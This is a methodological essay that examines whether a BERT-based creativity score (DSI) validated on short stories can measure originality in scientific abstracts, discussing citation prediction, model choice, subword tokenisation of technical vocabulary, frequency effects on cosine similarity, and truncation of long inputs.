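They used 60 stories trimmed to 90 words, 60 trimmed to 200 words, and 200 texts of 2,000 words from the Lancaster-Oslo-Bergen corpus, a standard collection that includes academic prose, journalism and fiction. They divided each text into equal pieces, scored every piece and averaged the scores. They repeated this with pieces of different sizes, which changed the length of the scored pieces but not the words. Scores rose with piece length and levelled off at 30 words for the first set, 50 for the second and 200 for the third. At those lengths and above, the averages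 correlated above 0.96 with the score of the full text.

Much of the early rise probably comes from the formula. Of the $N(2N-1)$ pairs, $N$ compare a word with itself one layer later, and these distances should be close to zero. They make up 5% of the pairs in a 10-word text but only 0.6% in a 90-word text. If all the other pairs averaged 0.84, the score would be 0.80 at 10 words and just under 0.84 at 90. The actual averages in the first set were 0.80 and 0.84.

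The abstracts scored by Culbert and colleagues, at 200 to 300 words, are long enough for DSI to give a stable score, because in tests on 2,000-word texts the scores were already steady at 200 words. Culbert and colleagues overlook those texts. They describe the length tests as reaching 200 words and conclude that their abstracts lie outside the tested lengths.

But this study compared DSI scores only with other DSI scores, and nobody rated the creativity of the 2,000-word texts. A score can rank long texts consistently without ranking them by creativity, and the results for the superpower stories suggest that DSI does this. If abstracts behaved like stories of similar length, the table implies that DSI's correlation with expert ratings would be between about 0.35 and 0.5. It could be lower because abstracts are a different genre.

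### From stories to abstracts

Culbert, Kenett and Mayr (2025), in *Originality in scientific titles and abstracts can predict citation count*, first applied DSI to 99,557 papers from Web of Science, a large bibliographic database. Later that year they drew a new sample of 51,200 papers from 80 subjects, published from 1994 onwards and balanced over time. This second study included the lichen paper. Besides BERT and SciBERT, they tried Gemini, a Google model.

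The sentence-based formula in the second study joins a sentence's token vectors from one layer end to end, then takes the cosine distance between every pair of sentences. The lichen title's 26 tokens give a list of 26,624 numbers (26 times 1,024), while a 40-token sentence would give 40,960. Taken literally, the formula works only for sentences with the same number of tokens, because a cosine needs two lists of equal length.

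If the software filled up the shorter list with zeros, sentence length would affect the score. For example, if every token in a 20-token sentence and a 40-token sentence had the same vector, the sentences' cosine similarity would be $\sqrt{20/40}$, or 0.71, and the distance of 0.29 would come entirely from length. The software would also compare each token only with the token in the same position in the other sentence.

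The written description may simplify what the code does, but the sizes of the scores give some reason for concern. Stories in the original studies averaged between 0.80 and 0.85, while abstracts in the second study averaged 0.60 with BERT. In Culbert and colleagues' first study, the averages for individual subjects were about 0.68 to 0.72. The highest score among the 51,200 papers in the second study was 0.70, which would have been about average in the first.

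Culbert and colleagues suggest that the new sample caused the drop. That seems unlikely, because the gap is more than four times the standard deviation of the scores (0.022). A change in the calculation is a more natural explanation, and it would mean that scores can't be compared directly even between two studies by the same team.

### Citations as a stand-in for originality

Culbert and colleagues had no originality ratings, so they used citations as their criterion. For the 41,600 papers published by the end of 2019, they predicted the logarithm of each paper's citations after five years. With field, publication year and number of authors held constant, a paper one standard deviation higher on BERT-DSI had about 6% more citations. For SciBERT-DSI the difference was 0.4%, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

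The model with BERT-DSI explains 10.3% of the variation in citations, and the model with SciBERT-DSI explains 10.1%. Both figures include the contribution of the control variables. Since SciBERT-DSI contributes essentially nothing, the controls alone explain roughly 10.1%, and BERT-DSI adds about 0.2 percentage points. This is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.05 after accounting for the controls. The effect is statistically significant because the sample is so large.

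Even the 0.2 points may not reflect originality. The controls include five broad fields but not the 80 subjects within them. Cell biology and ornithology are both life sciences, yet they differ in vocabulary and probably in how often papers cite one another. If subjects with high BERT-DSI also have many citations, the score would predict citations without measuring anything about the individual paper. Culbert and colleagues suspect that the relationship between the score and citations differs considerably between subjects.

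The link to citations also varied between samples. A model with only DSI and field explained 13% of the variation in citations in the first study and 3% in the second. Culbert and colleagues suggest that differences in the mix of subjects or publication years could be responsible. In the second study, the correlation between BERT-DSI and citations weakened steadily over time. SciBERT-DSI had a slight negative correlation with citations in the most recent papers and in single-author papers.

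### Changing the model

Replacing BERT with SciBERT also tests the score's reliability. BERT-DSI and SciBERT-DSI correlate at 0.70 across papers, so they share about half their variation. SciBERT-DSI was higher than BERT-DSI for all but two of the 51,200 papers.

Averages by field depend on the model too. The last column gives the correlation between the two models' average scores for the subjects in each field:

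| Field | Average BERT-DSI | Average SciBERT-DSI | Agreement between subject averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life sciences and biomedicine | 0.614 | 0.659 | 0.61 |
| Physical sciences | 0.605 | 0.655 | 0.97 |
| Technology | 0.591 | 0.647 | 0.82 |
| Social sciences | 0.588 | 0.656 | 0.30 |

With BERT, life-science abstracts score 0.026 higher on originality than social-science abstracts, a gap of more than one standard deviation. With SciBERT the gap is 0.003, less than a fifth of a standard deviation. A researcher would therefore report that life-science abstracts are clearly more original if they used BERT, but not if they used SciBERT.

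The agreement figures come from only 19 or 20 subjects per field, so they are rough. The 95% interval for the social sciences runs from about −0.18 to 0.66 and overlaps with the interval for the life sciences. The near-perfect agreement in the physical sciences is well outside the social sciences interval.

Culbert and colleagues were surprised that SciBERT didn't do better. They propose that training on biomedical papers taught SciBERT to represent scientific concepts more than the structure of language, which would explain its disagreement with BERT in the life sciences. But agreement is lowest in the social sciences, which SciBERT's training corpus barely covers. The authors acknowledge that the computer-science subjects, which the corpus does cover, show no unusual disagreement.

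A simpler difference is the relative depth of the layers. Johnson and colleagues used layers 6 and 7 of the larger BERT, about a quarter of the way through its 24 layers. SciBERT has only 12 layers, so its layers 6 and 7 are just past the middle. Layers 3 and 4 would be at the same relative depth as in the original.

Replacing BERT with SciBERT changed the training text, the vocabulary, the size of the model and the relative depth of the layers used, all at once. Running the smaller BERT at layers 6 and 7 would remove the differences in size and relative depth, though layers at the same relative depth may still represent different things. Culbert and colleagues raise the choice of layers as a possible reason for SciBERT's poor predictions, and point out that choosing better ones would require rated texts.

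The Gemini scores correlated with neither of the others. The service returns a single vector per sentence, probably from the model's last layer, so Culbert and colleagues had to change the formula. Their printed formula adds up the distances between all pairs of sentences and divides by $2n$, where $n$ is the number of sentences. Since $n$ sentences form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, the result equals the average distance multiplied by $(n-1)/4$, which is 1 for a five-sentence abstract and 2.25 for a ten-sentence one.

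If the code follows the printed formula, Gemini-DSI mostly reflects the number of sentences, which would explain why it doesn't correlate with the other measures. But the $2n$ may be a misprint for "$n$ choose 2", the correct number of pairs. The missing correlation could equally mean that the originality signal is absent from the Gemini scores, as Culbert and colleagues concluded, or from the BERT scores.

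### Separating the causes

The abstracts are longer than most of the rated stories, and they use technical vocabulary, including many specialist terms that BERT's tokeniser breaks into fragments. They are also less cleanly formatted, because the database contains stray character codes and words run together. The highest BERT score in the sample went to an abstract that ends in a long list of new fungus species. Scores also dropped unexpectedly in the mid-1990s, which may be partly an artefact of the database.

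The genre also changed. Johnson and colleagues asked their writers for creative stories, which gave them a reason to bring distant ideas together. An abstract reports what a study did, and it can contain distant words because the study had many parts or because it lists the study's samples. Johnson and colleagues warn that a string of random words would probably get a high DSI score, since the words would come from unrelated contexts. This is a minor problem for stories written in good faith, but a list of species names is closer to the case they describe.

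The writers were different as well. To address authors' command of English, Culbert and colleagues cite the comparison of native and second-language speakers in the table. The score's correlation with ratings was 0.66 for native speakers and 0.52 for second-language speakers, a difference that could be chance. But the two groups had nearly identical scores on an English vocabulary test, so the comparison is weak evidence about scientists who write English less well.

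The criterion changed from ratings to citations, and that prevents anyone from working out how much the other changes matter. Suppose DSI is connected to citations only through originality. Then, in a simple linear model,

$$r(\text{DSI, citations}) = r(\text{DSI, originality}) \times r(\text{originality, citations})$$

The left side is about 0.05 for BERT. That could be 0.5 × 0.1, if DSI works as well on abstracts as on medium-length stories but original papers get few extra citations. It could also be 0.1 × 0.5, if original papers attract more citations but DSI hardly detects originality. The citation data fit both equally well. If DSI is also connected to citations through subject or vocabulary, the data would fit even a correlation of zero between DSI and originality.

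The comparison between models has the same problem. Culbert and colleagues found that BERT predicted citations better than SciBERT in their data, but it doesn't follow that BERT measures originality better. SciBERT may have lost the originality signal, or it may have removed a nuisance variable that made BERT-DSI correlate with citations. In the second case, SciBERT would be the better measure despite its null result.

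Culbert and colleagues acknowledge that the step from short stories to longer texts is untested, that they had no human ratings of scientific originality, and that citations are only an assumed indicator of it. Yet they conclude that DSI "captures a critical dimension of scientific papers", which they identify as originality. Their evidence is that the scores have a similar bell-shaped distribution in every field, stay fairly stable after 1997 and predict citations. Average word length would probably show the first two patterns too, and the citation result rests on the 0.2 percentage points.

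They ask for a collection of scientific papers with human originality ratings, and even a modest collection would be enough to tell a useful score from a useless one. For example, if ecologists rated 300 abstracts from their own field and DSI correlated with the ratings at 0.4, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.30 to 0.49.

Researchers could then change one thing at a time in the same abstracts and check whether the scores agree better with the ratings. They could correct the formatting, shorten each text to 60 words while keeping its main claim, or replace technical terms with plain ones. They could also compare layers and models against ratings, as Johnson and colleagues did for stories. If shortening the abstracts improved agreement, that would suggest that length was part of the problem. A correlation near zero in every version would suggest that spread between words isn't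 what makes an abstract original.

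## Vocabulary mismatch: specialist words split into pieces

A text has a vocabulary mismatch when it uses words that the tokeniser breaks into fragments or that were rare in the model's training data. Johnson and colleagues validated DSI on stories about stamps, letters and superpowers. Most words in such stories are common enough to have their own entry in BERT's vocabulary, but scientific abstracts contain many words that have no entry, such as "epiphyte".

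### How the tokeniser splits a word

The program that builds a vocabulary like BERT's starts from single characters. It repeatedly joins neighbouring pieces that occur together unusually often, and stops when the vocabulary reaches its size limit. A "##" prefix distinguishes pieces that continue a word from pieces that start one.

The tokeniser splits a new word by taking the longest vocabulary entry that matches its beginning, then repeating this on what is left. In the version of BERT that Culbert and colleagues use, the longest entry that can start "epiphyte" is the single letter "e". The tokeniser then splits the remaining "piphyte" into "##pi", "##phy" and "##te". It never goes back to try a better split. None of the pieces matches the Greek parts of the word, "epi" (upon) and "phyte" (plant).

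The lower-case version of BERT splits "glutamate", the name of a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells, into "g", "##lu", "##tama" and "##te". It splits "marinate" into "marina" and "##te". The last piece of both words therefore has the same starting vector, and the model's later layers have to use the neighbouring tokens to distinguish the two uses.

BERT splits some chemical names into more pieces than most words. Shiraee Kasmaee, Khodadad and colleagues (2025) report in *ChEmbed* that it splits "acetaminophen" into five pieces ("ace", "tam", "ino", "ph", "en") and "nitrophenylphosphate" into eight. In the word-level tasks of *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference* (2021), words rarely have more than four pieces. Newer language models still split ordinary words. For example, *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) reports that one tokeniser splits "bury" into "b" and "ury".

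### A vector for every word

Older methods such as Word2Vec have no vector for a word outside their vocabulary, but a model that splits words into pieces can always produce one, because in the worst case it splits the word into single characters.

Ahmed, Wu and Botev (2025), in *Evaluating Embedding Frameworks for Scientific Domain*, compared the two approaches on 566 pairs of medical terms that healthcare professionals had rated for similarity. They trained Word2Vec on about 2.5 million scientific abstracts, which gave it a vocabulary of 1.4 million words. Word2Vec still returned an error value instead of a similarity for 189 of the pairs, because each contained at least one word outside its vocabulary.

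Word2Vec's cosines correlated with the ratings at up to 0.51 on the pairs in its vocabulary. When Ahmed and colleagues trained it on word pieces instead, it produced a cosine for all 566 pairs, but the correlation was only 0.22 to 0.29 on the 189 difficult ones. FastText, which builds a word's vector from its letter sequences, reached 0.37 on those pairs and 0.54 on the rest. Some of the drop may come from the words themselves, since words missing from the vocabulary are rarer and perhaps harder to rate.

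A researcher who gets 189 plausible cosines has no warning that something is wrong, as they would if a third of the pairs returned errors. Software can also hide the errors. Word2Vec ranks first in the summary for this test because the correlation leaves out the pairs it couldn't score.

### Fragmented words, rare words and specialist senses

Splitting is the most visible kind of vocabulary mismatch, but a word can be a single token and still have a poor vector.

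"Epiphyte" and "glutamate" are fragmented words. The model has to assemble their meaning from pieces that also occur in unrelated words.

A rare whole word has its own entry, but the model has had few chances to learn its vector. This is unusual with BERT's original vocabulary, because words get entries by being frequent. It becomes common when someone adds entries later. For example, Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues added "nitrophenyl" to their model as a single token, and its vector started out as random numbers. The tokeniser now keeps the word whole, but the model has to learn its vector from further training.

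Common words can also have specialist senses. In the lichen abstract, "matrix" means the land that surrounds a patch of forest, a standard usage in landscape ecology. The word is a single token and common in general English, so checking for split or rare words would not reveal the mismatch. BERT's starting vector for such a word blends its senses. According to Zhao, Dufter and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing*, the nearest neighbours of "suit" include "lawsuit", "suited" and "slacks".

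The later layers can often separate the senses. Zhao and colleagues used Wikipedia sentences in which each target word carries one of 34 labels, such as "organization" for Apple the company and "food" for the fruit. They trained simple classifiers to recover the label from BERT's vectors, and reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of almost 85 out of 100. Most of the benefit of context came from a few words on either side of the target.

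But because BERT was trained on Wikipedia and the labels are broad, the result doesn't show that BERT can tell a landscape matrix from a mathematical one. Switching to a scientific model such as SciBERT may not help either, because its training papers are mostly biomedical, and in biomedicine "matrix" often means the material between cells.

### How fragments change the arithmetic

Even if every piece had a good vector, splitting would change how much each word counts. Suppose a sentence has ten words and the tokeniser splits one of them into four pieces. The sentence now has 13 tokens, and the specialist term takes 4/13 of the average, or 31%, instead of 1/10. In general, a term with $p$ pieces in a text of $W$ words, where all the other words stay whole, has the share

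$$\frac{p}{W-1+p}$$

The effect is larger for scores that average the distances between all pairs, as DSI does. Ten words form 45 pairs, and a specialist term among them is in 9 (20%). If the term splits into four pieces, the resulting 13 tokens form 78 pairs, and 42 of these (54%) include a piece of the term. Six of those 42 compare two pieces of the term with each other.

Real sentences can be more extreme. Zhao and colleagues quote the opening of one about "three neurotransmitters that play important roles in adolescent brain development". With "are glutamate" added, it has 12 words but 20 tokens, because BERT splits "neurotransmitters" into six pieces and "glutamate" into four. These two words therefore account for half the tokens in the average. Zhao and colleagues' classifiers failed on this sentence, and they suspect that noise from the short pieces outweighed the clue in "brain development".

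Splitting a term can raise or lower a spread score without any change in the sentence's meaning, depending on how far apart the pieces are. Suppose any two ordinary words in the ten-word sentence are 0.8 apart and the term is 0.9 from each of them. The average distance between whole words is 0.82. The average distance between tokens is 0.80 if the term's pieces are close together (0.2 apart) and 0.85 if they are as far apart as ordinary words.

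Researchers can correct the weights by first averaging each word's pieces into one vector, although this doesn't improve the vector itself. Studies of word meaning usually include this step, but ordinary pooling over a whole text skips it.

### Experiments on rare words

Early evidence that BERT handles rare words badly comes from fill-in-the-blank questions. In *Rare Words*, Schick and Schütze (2020) gave BERT sentences such as "A lime is a ___" and recorded its most probable completions. These were "lime", "lemon" and "fruit" for "lime", but "noun", "horse" and "dog" for "kumquat".

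The full test takes thousands of words and their correct answers from WordNet, a dictionary that links words by meaning. It groups the words by whether they occur fewer than 10 times, 10 to 99 times, or at least 100 times in a collection of Wikipedia text. Each question scores 1 if BERT's first completion is correct, 1/2 if the second is, and so on, and the mean reciprocal rank is the average of these scores. On questions that ask for a word's category, the smaller BERT scored 0.28 for rare words, 0.33 for the middle group and 0.42 for frequent words.

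Schick and Schütze's remedy, attentive mimicking, trains a separate model to produce a vector for a word from its spelling and from sentences that contain it. The model learns by reproducing BERT's vectors for frequent words, then supplies new vectors for rare words. Their follow-up, *BERTRAM* (2020), describes a more powerful version that uses BERT itself to read the sentences. Across all question types, plain BERT scored 0.112 on rare words, attentive mimicking 0.251 and BERTRAM 0.269.

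Those figures exaggerate the problem for scientific terms, because nearly half of the rare items are deliberate misspellings, such as "chepmistry", on which BERT scored only 0.02. By my calculation from the breakdown by question type in *Rare Words*, BERT scored about 0.20 on correctly spelled rare words, and the misspellings account for about four fifths of the gain from attentive mimicking on rare words. The middle group contains no misspellings, so BERTRAM's improvement there, from 0.234 to 0.367, is better evidence that a model can learn good vectors for unusual words.

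Schick and Schütze also modified text-classification datasets so that accuracy depended more on rare words. They replaced the words that a trained BERT model relied on with rare synonyms. On these datasets, BERTRAM improved accuracy by up to 25 percentage points over plain BERT.

These experiments test word prediction and text classification, but not the cosines between vectors that embedding scores depend on. They also don't separate the effects of rarity and splitting, because rare words are usually the ones that get split.

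### Experiments on split words

Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel (2024), in *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content*, test cosines directly and control for frequency. Their dataset contains word pairs in which BERT splits neither word, one word or both. They averaged each word's BERT vectors over ten sentences, then compared the cosines with a reference similarity based on the words' positions in WordNet. This reference is imperfect. It correlates with human ratings at about 0.55 to 0.64 for nouns in three of four older datasets, and less well for verbs.

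The table gives the rank correlations for the smaller BERT. The matched columns use only words within a narrow band of frequency.

| Kind of word | Neither split | One split | Both split | Neither (matched) | One (matched) | Both (matched) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns with one sense | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Nouns with several senses | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
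| Verbs with one sense | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Verbs with several senses | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

Splitting a word into pieces usually lowers the correlation, in most cases by less than 0.1, and the drop remains among words of similar frequency. The drop is clear for nouns with one sense but absent for nouns with several, and most technical terms are probably closest to nouns with one sense.

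Rarity alone did little harm when BERT kept words whole. Among unsplit nouns with one sense, the correlation was 0.52 for both the rarer and the more common pairs. This depended partly on the ten example sentences. When Garí Soler and colleagues gave BERT the words without context, the correlation was 0.37 for the rarer pairs and 0.43 for the more common ones.

The size of the cosines is a bigger problem for measurement than the correlations. Pairs in which BERT splits both words had clearly higher cosines on average than the other pairs, although the reference similarities had the same distribution whether BERT split neither, one or both words. A cosine that is high for two whole words may therefore be average for two split words.

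Garí Soler and colleagues trained a classifier to decide, from the cosine alone, whether a word meant the same in two sentences. The training pairs contained only words that BERT keeps whole. When BERT split the word in both sentences, the classifier recognised only 18 of the 97 cases where the meaning differed. With equal numbers of same and different cases, it was right 57% of the time, compared with 70% for whole words. A researcher who chooses a cut-off on everyday vocabulary and applies it to technical vocabulary would run into the same problem.

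Splitting can't be the only cause of the high cosines. Garí Soler and colleagues also tested CharacterBERT, which reads words letter by letter instead of splitting them into pieces. The words that BERT would split still had higher cosines in CharacterBERT in pairs of different words. These words are rarer, so rarity is a likely explanation.

Splitting words into more pieces didn't reliably make their vectors worse. For nouns with one sense, BERT's correlation was 0.37 when the two split words had five or fewer pieces in total and 0.49 when they had more. The position of the splits seems to matter somewhat. For verbs with several senses, the correlation was 0.48 when the splits left the words' roots intact and 0.32 when they cut through a root. But for nouns with one sense, it was slightly lower when the roots were intact.

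The best layer also differed. In most groups, split words did worse than whole words in early layers and caught up in later ones, as the model added information from the context. DSI uses layers a quarter of the way through the larger BERT, so it may take its vectors before the specialist terms have caught up. The study used the smaller BERT, and nobody has tested this on DSI.

### Word frequency and cosine

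*Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (2016) describes a frequency effect in older word vectors, where words of similar frequency are closer together than their meanings justify. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, found that frequency also distorts cosines in BERT. They estimated how often each word occurs in BERT's training text, then looked at 5,423 pairs of sentences that share a word. Experts had labelled whether the shared word has the same meaning in both sentences.

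The more frequent the word, the lower the cosine between its two occurrences. Frequency explained 13% of the variation in cosine among pairs that experts judged to have the same meaning and 14% among the other pairs. Zhou and colleagues then chose the cosine cut-off that best separated the two groups. In the tenth of pairs with the most frequent words, experts judged 54% to have the same meaning, but the cut-off classified only 25% that way.

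Among pairs of words that people had rated for similarity from 1 to 10, frequent words also had lower cosines, even with the ratings held constant.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that geometry explains this. A frequent word's vectors vary more from sentence to sentence. For 39,621 words, they took ten occurrences each and calculated the smallest sphere that contains all ten vectors. The sphere's radius correlated with the logarithm of the word's frequency at 0.62. If the centre of the sphere is at distance $d$ from the origin and its radius is $r$, the lowest possible cosine between two vectors inside it is

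$$1 - 2\left(\frac{r}{d}\right)^2$$

The worst-case cosine is 0.82 when $r/d = 0.3$ and 0.28 when $r/d = 0.6$, so two vectors for the same word can have a much lower cosine if the word's sphere is wide. The average cosine depends on how the vectors are distributed inside the sphere.

To correct for word frequency, Zhou and colleagues added it to a regression alongside cosine, but the share of variation in human ratings that they could explain rose only from 44.3% to 44.6%. *Word Embedding for Social Sciences* (2022), a survey, describes a method that discounts a vector's length according to the word's frequency, and reports that it solves the problem for frequent words. This method requires frequency counts for the model's training text.

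Specialist vocabulary doesn't raise or lower a distance-based novelty score predictably. The findings on split words and on frequency both suggest that unfamiliar vocabulary raises cosines. This would make a text full of technical terms look more uniform than it is, so the score would understate its novelty. But the lichen abstract and the abstract that ends in a list of new fungus species are both full of specialist terms, and they have the lowest and highest BERT scores in mycology.

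### Replacing or extending the vocabulary

SciBERT replaces BERT's whole vocabulary with one of about the same size, so its added scientific terms take the place of general ones. SciBERT may therefore split some everyday words that BERT keeps whole, which could matter for a sample that mixes scientific and ordinary prose.

Beltagy and colleagues measured the vocabulary's contribution by training a version of SciBERT that kept BERT's original vocabulary. Averaged over their scientific language tasks, SciBERT's own vocabulary added 0.60 points (F1 out of 100). SciBERT's total advantage over BERT was 2.11 points, and they suspect that most of it came from the scientific training text. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of vocabulary, because the version with BERT's vocabulary continued from BERT's weights while the other started from scratch.

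Adding tokens to an existing model takes less computation than training a new one. Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues filled 900 of the 994 unused slots in an encoder's BERT vocabulary with chemical fragments, so that "acetaminophen" is split into "acet", "amino" and "phen". They trained versions of the encoder with and without the new tokens on 1.7 million pairs of questions and chemistry passages.

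The main test was to find the passage that answers a question, scored by mean reciprocal rank within the first ten results. The original encoder scored 0.781. Further training raised this to 0.879 without new tokens and to between 0.869 and 0.882 with them, depending on the training schedule. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from the further training. The new tokens made a clearer difference in a second test, which searched for compounds by their chemical role.

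Other recent work also finds that less splitting doesn't guarantee better results:

- *Why Advanced Encoders Lag on Sparse Retrieval?* (2026) moves an encoder to chemistry vocabularies of different sizes. Splitting fell steadily as the vocabulary grew, but search quality peaked at 10,000 tokens on one dataset and 40,000 on another. The suggested reason is that large vocabularies contain rare tokens that a short training run barely touches.
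- *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) reports that enlarging an Arabic vocabulary from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens reduced splitting throughout, without necessarily improving the model's accuracy.
- In *Learning Faster with Better Tokens* (2026), a model that summarises specialist documents gained more from new tokens in medicine than in law, where fewer words were missing from the vocabulary. In two sets of eight comparisons on difficult texts, new tokens beat further training alone six times in one set and three times in the other.

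Most of this work is about search, summaries or prediction. *Incorporating Domain Knowledge into Materials Tokenization* (2025) comes closer to measurement. It uses a tokeniser that keeps the names of materials intact, represents words by averaging the vectors of their pieces, and lists their nearest neighbours. These neighbours are more relevant to materials science than those found with other tokenisers. This is encouraging, but it is a much weaker test than agreement with expert ratings.

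Changing how words are split without retraining the model can make results worse. Garí Soler and colleagues tried FLOTA, a method that uses the longest available pieces and sometimes drops part of a word. BERT's correlations fell for every kind of word, probably in part because it had never been trained on words split that way.

None of these remedies is designed to handle specialist senses, because they address split words and "matrix" was never split. Further training on papers from the relevant field could help, since it gives the model examples of how that field uses the word.

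Each of these remedies also changes the measure. Further training of the encoder that Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues started from lowered the average cosine between two chemistry passages from 0.570 to 0.030. The new model is much better at search but worse at sorting chemistry texts into clusters. A novelty score based on its distances would be on a different scale, and an earlier comparison with expert ratings would no longer apply. A researcher who adapts a model to a field therefore has to validate the score again.

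### Counting pieces per word

Before calculating any scores, a researcher can detect fragmentation by dividing the number of tokens by the number of words. Specialists call this average number of pieces per word fertility. The lichen title has 17 words and 24 tokens, excluding the opening and closing markers, so its fertility is 1.41. A sentence like "She put a stamp on the letter and sent it to her son" should have a fertility of 1, or very close to it.

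The comparison that matters is between the texts used to validate the score and the new texts. It takes four steps:

1. Run the scoring model's own tokeniser on both sets of texts. Values from BERT's and SciBERT's tokenisers aren't interchangeable. Leave out the markers and punctuation, because BERT gives each punctuation mark its own token.
2. Calculate pieces per word for each text, and the share of words that are split. A text with a few very long chemical names and a text with many mildly split words can have the same average.
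3. Compare the whole distributions. If the validation stories run from 1.0 to 1.1 and most abstracts are above 1.3, the abstracts are outside the validated range for vocabulary, whatever their length.
4. Within the new texts, check whether the score rises or falls with pieces per word. If it does, fragmentation may be a nuisance variable, and the researcher should see whether the relationship survives within a single subfield.

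Token counts are likely to differ when a score is applied to technical instead of everyday writing. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) notes that a technical paper will probably need more tokens than a general essay of the same length.

No one has established a cut-off above which scores become invalid, and the evidence on splitting suggests that no universal one exists. *TokEval* (2026), which evaluates tokenisers across many languages, finds that more splitting is associated with worse text prediction in the languages the model trained on, but with better prediction once untrained languages are included. A high value means that the earlier validation doesn't cover the new texts, but it doesn't measure how wrong the scores are.

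A researcher can test whether vocabulary alone could produce the differences in originality scores between fields by borrowing the method that Schick and Schütze used on their datasets. The researcher would replace some common words in stories that people have already rated with rare synonyms that the tokeniser splits, then score the stories again. The plots haven't changed, so a sound originality score should barely change either. If the scores shift by as much as the usual difference between two stories, vocabulary alone could explain the differences between fields.

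A low value rules out only fragmentation. To check for rare whole words, the researcher can compare word frequencies in the two sets of texts, using Wikipedia counts as a rough guide to what BERT trained on. The best way to check for specialist senses is to list the most common unsplit words in the new texts and ask someone from the field which of them have a technical meaning.

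## Input length: truncation, pooling and the blurring of long texts

Splitting specialist words into pieces also makes a text's input longer, because input length is measured in tokens. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, which is well over 400 words of plain prose but only about 360 words of text as technical as the lichen title.

### Three limits on length

The maximum input is the largest number of tokens that a model or its software accepts. BERT learned one vector for each position up to 512 and has none for later positions, so it can't process a longer text in a single pass.

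An embedding model's training texts can be much shorter than its maximum input. The popular sentence encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2 is designed to allow 512 tokens. According to its Hugging Face description page, *all MiniLM L6 v2*, the developers limited training texts to 128 tokens, and the software cuts inputs at 256 tokens by default.

The lengths at which a score has been validated can be shorter still. Suppose ecologists rated the novelty of abstracts from a journal with a 150-word limit, and a score based on BERT vectors agreed well with their ratings. A researcher then applies the score to a journal that allows 350 words. At the lichen title's rate of 1.41 tokens per word, the longest abstracts come to about 495 tokens. BERT accepts them whole, and its training included passages of that length, so the longer abstracts cause no visible problem. But nobody has compared the score with ratings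 for any abstract over 150 words, and the agreement could weaken, as DSI's did on the longest stories.

### Silent truncation

When a text is too long, embedding software often drops the end of it and returns a normal-looking vector. A user complained that Sentence Transformers does this to all-MiniLM-L6-v2 inputs without any message, in a discussion where the software's maintainer, Tom Aarsen, replied (*"max_seq_length": 512 in sentence_bert_config.json*). The cut-off can also depend on how the researcher loads the model. Another user, luciancap001, found that the tokeniser on its own returned up to 512 tokens (*Model Card describes input size as 256 but Tokenizer is using 512*). Two researchers could therefore use the same model on the same abstracts and score different amounts of text.

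A 256-token limit cuts off a 350-word technical abstract after roughly the first 180 words. Abstracts usually begin with background and give their findings later, so a novelty score would mostly reflect the background. Two abstracts with the same first 180 words would have a cosine similarity of exactly 1, even if their findings differed.

Truncation also affects technical texts more. A 230-word abstract in plain language would fit within 256 tokens, but a technical one averaging 1.41 tokens per word would lose about a fifth of its length. Researchers can detect truncation by running the model's tokeniser on every text and reporting how many exceed the limit.

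Raising the limit isn't always an improvement. Aarsen tested all-MiniLM-L6-v2 at several cut-offs on TREC-COVID, a search benchmark of papers about the coronavirus, many of them longer than 256 tokens. The scores measure the quality of the top ten results on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Tokens read | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search quality | 0.252 | 0.530 | 0.597 | 0.555 | 0.513 | 0.472 | 0.461 |

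Aarsen's explanation is that embedding models work best at the text lengths most common in their training data. The opening words of a paper probably also convey most of its topic, which is what matters for search. A novelty score depends on more than the topic, so this result doesn't justify scoring only 32 tokens. It does show that a model's vectors can get worse when the input includes more of the text.

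### Splitting a text into chunks

The usual alternative to truncation is to split the text into chunks that fit the model's input limit, compute a vector for each and combine the vectors. This keeps the whole text, but the score then also depends on the rule for combining them.

Averaging the chunk vectors gives every chunk the same weight. If a 276-token text is split into chunks of 256 tokens, the second chunk has only 20 tokens, perhaps one sentence, but makes up half the average. Weighting each chunk by its number of tokens fixes this.

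Some researchers might instead compare every chunk with earlier papers and keep the closest match. Long papers would then look less novel than short ones because they have more chunks that could match. If each chunk independently has a 10% chance of a close match, a paper with five chunks has a 41% chance of at least one.

Averaging the chunks' novelty scores avoids that problem, but a paper with one original chunk and four routine ones gets a mostly routine score. Whether that is right depends on what the score is meant to measure. Splitting also removes context. For example, a chunk that begins "This effect" doesn't include the sentence that named the effect.

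### The start of a text counts for more

Averaging weights all tokens equally, but the token vectors can depend on position. In *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024) found that the beginning of a text influences the final vector more than the end does.

The researchers took 200 texts from each of five collections, including medical papers, essays and product reviews. They inserted meaningless placeholder text at the start, middle or end of each text and compared the new vector with the original. The table gives the average cosine between the two vectors when the insertion was 20% of the content. A low cosine means that the insertion changed the vector a lot.

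| How the model represents position | Inserted at the start | Inserted at the end |
|---|---|---|
| A learned vector for each position, as in BERT | 0.885 | 0.963 |
| A rotation of each vector by an angle that depends on position (RoPE) | 0.819 | 0.968 |
| Weaker attention between distant tokens (ALiBi) | 0.981 | 0.999 |

Deleting text had a similar effect. When Lee and colleagues removed half the sentences, the median cosine similarity with the original was 10.6% lower if they removed them from the start rather than the end.

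Part of this gap may come from truncation. Lee and colleagues cut the end off texts that were too long for a model. If a text already filled the input, placeholder text added at the end would be cut off and couldn't change the vector, while placeholder text added at the start would push real content past the limit.

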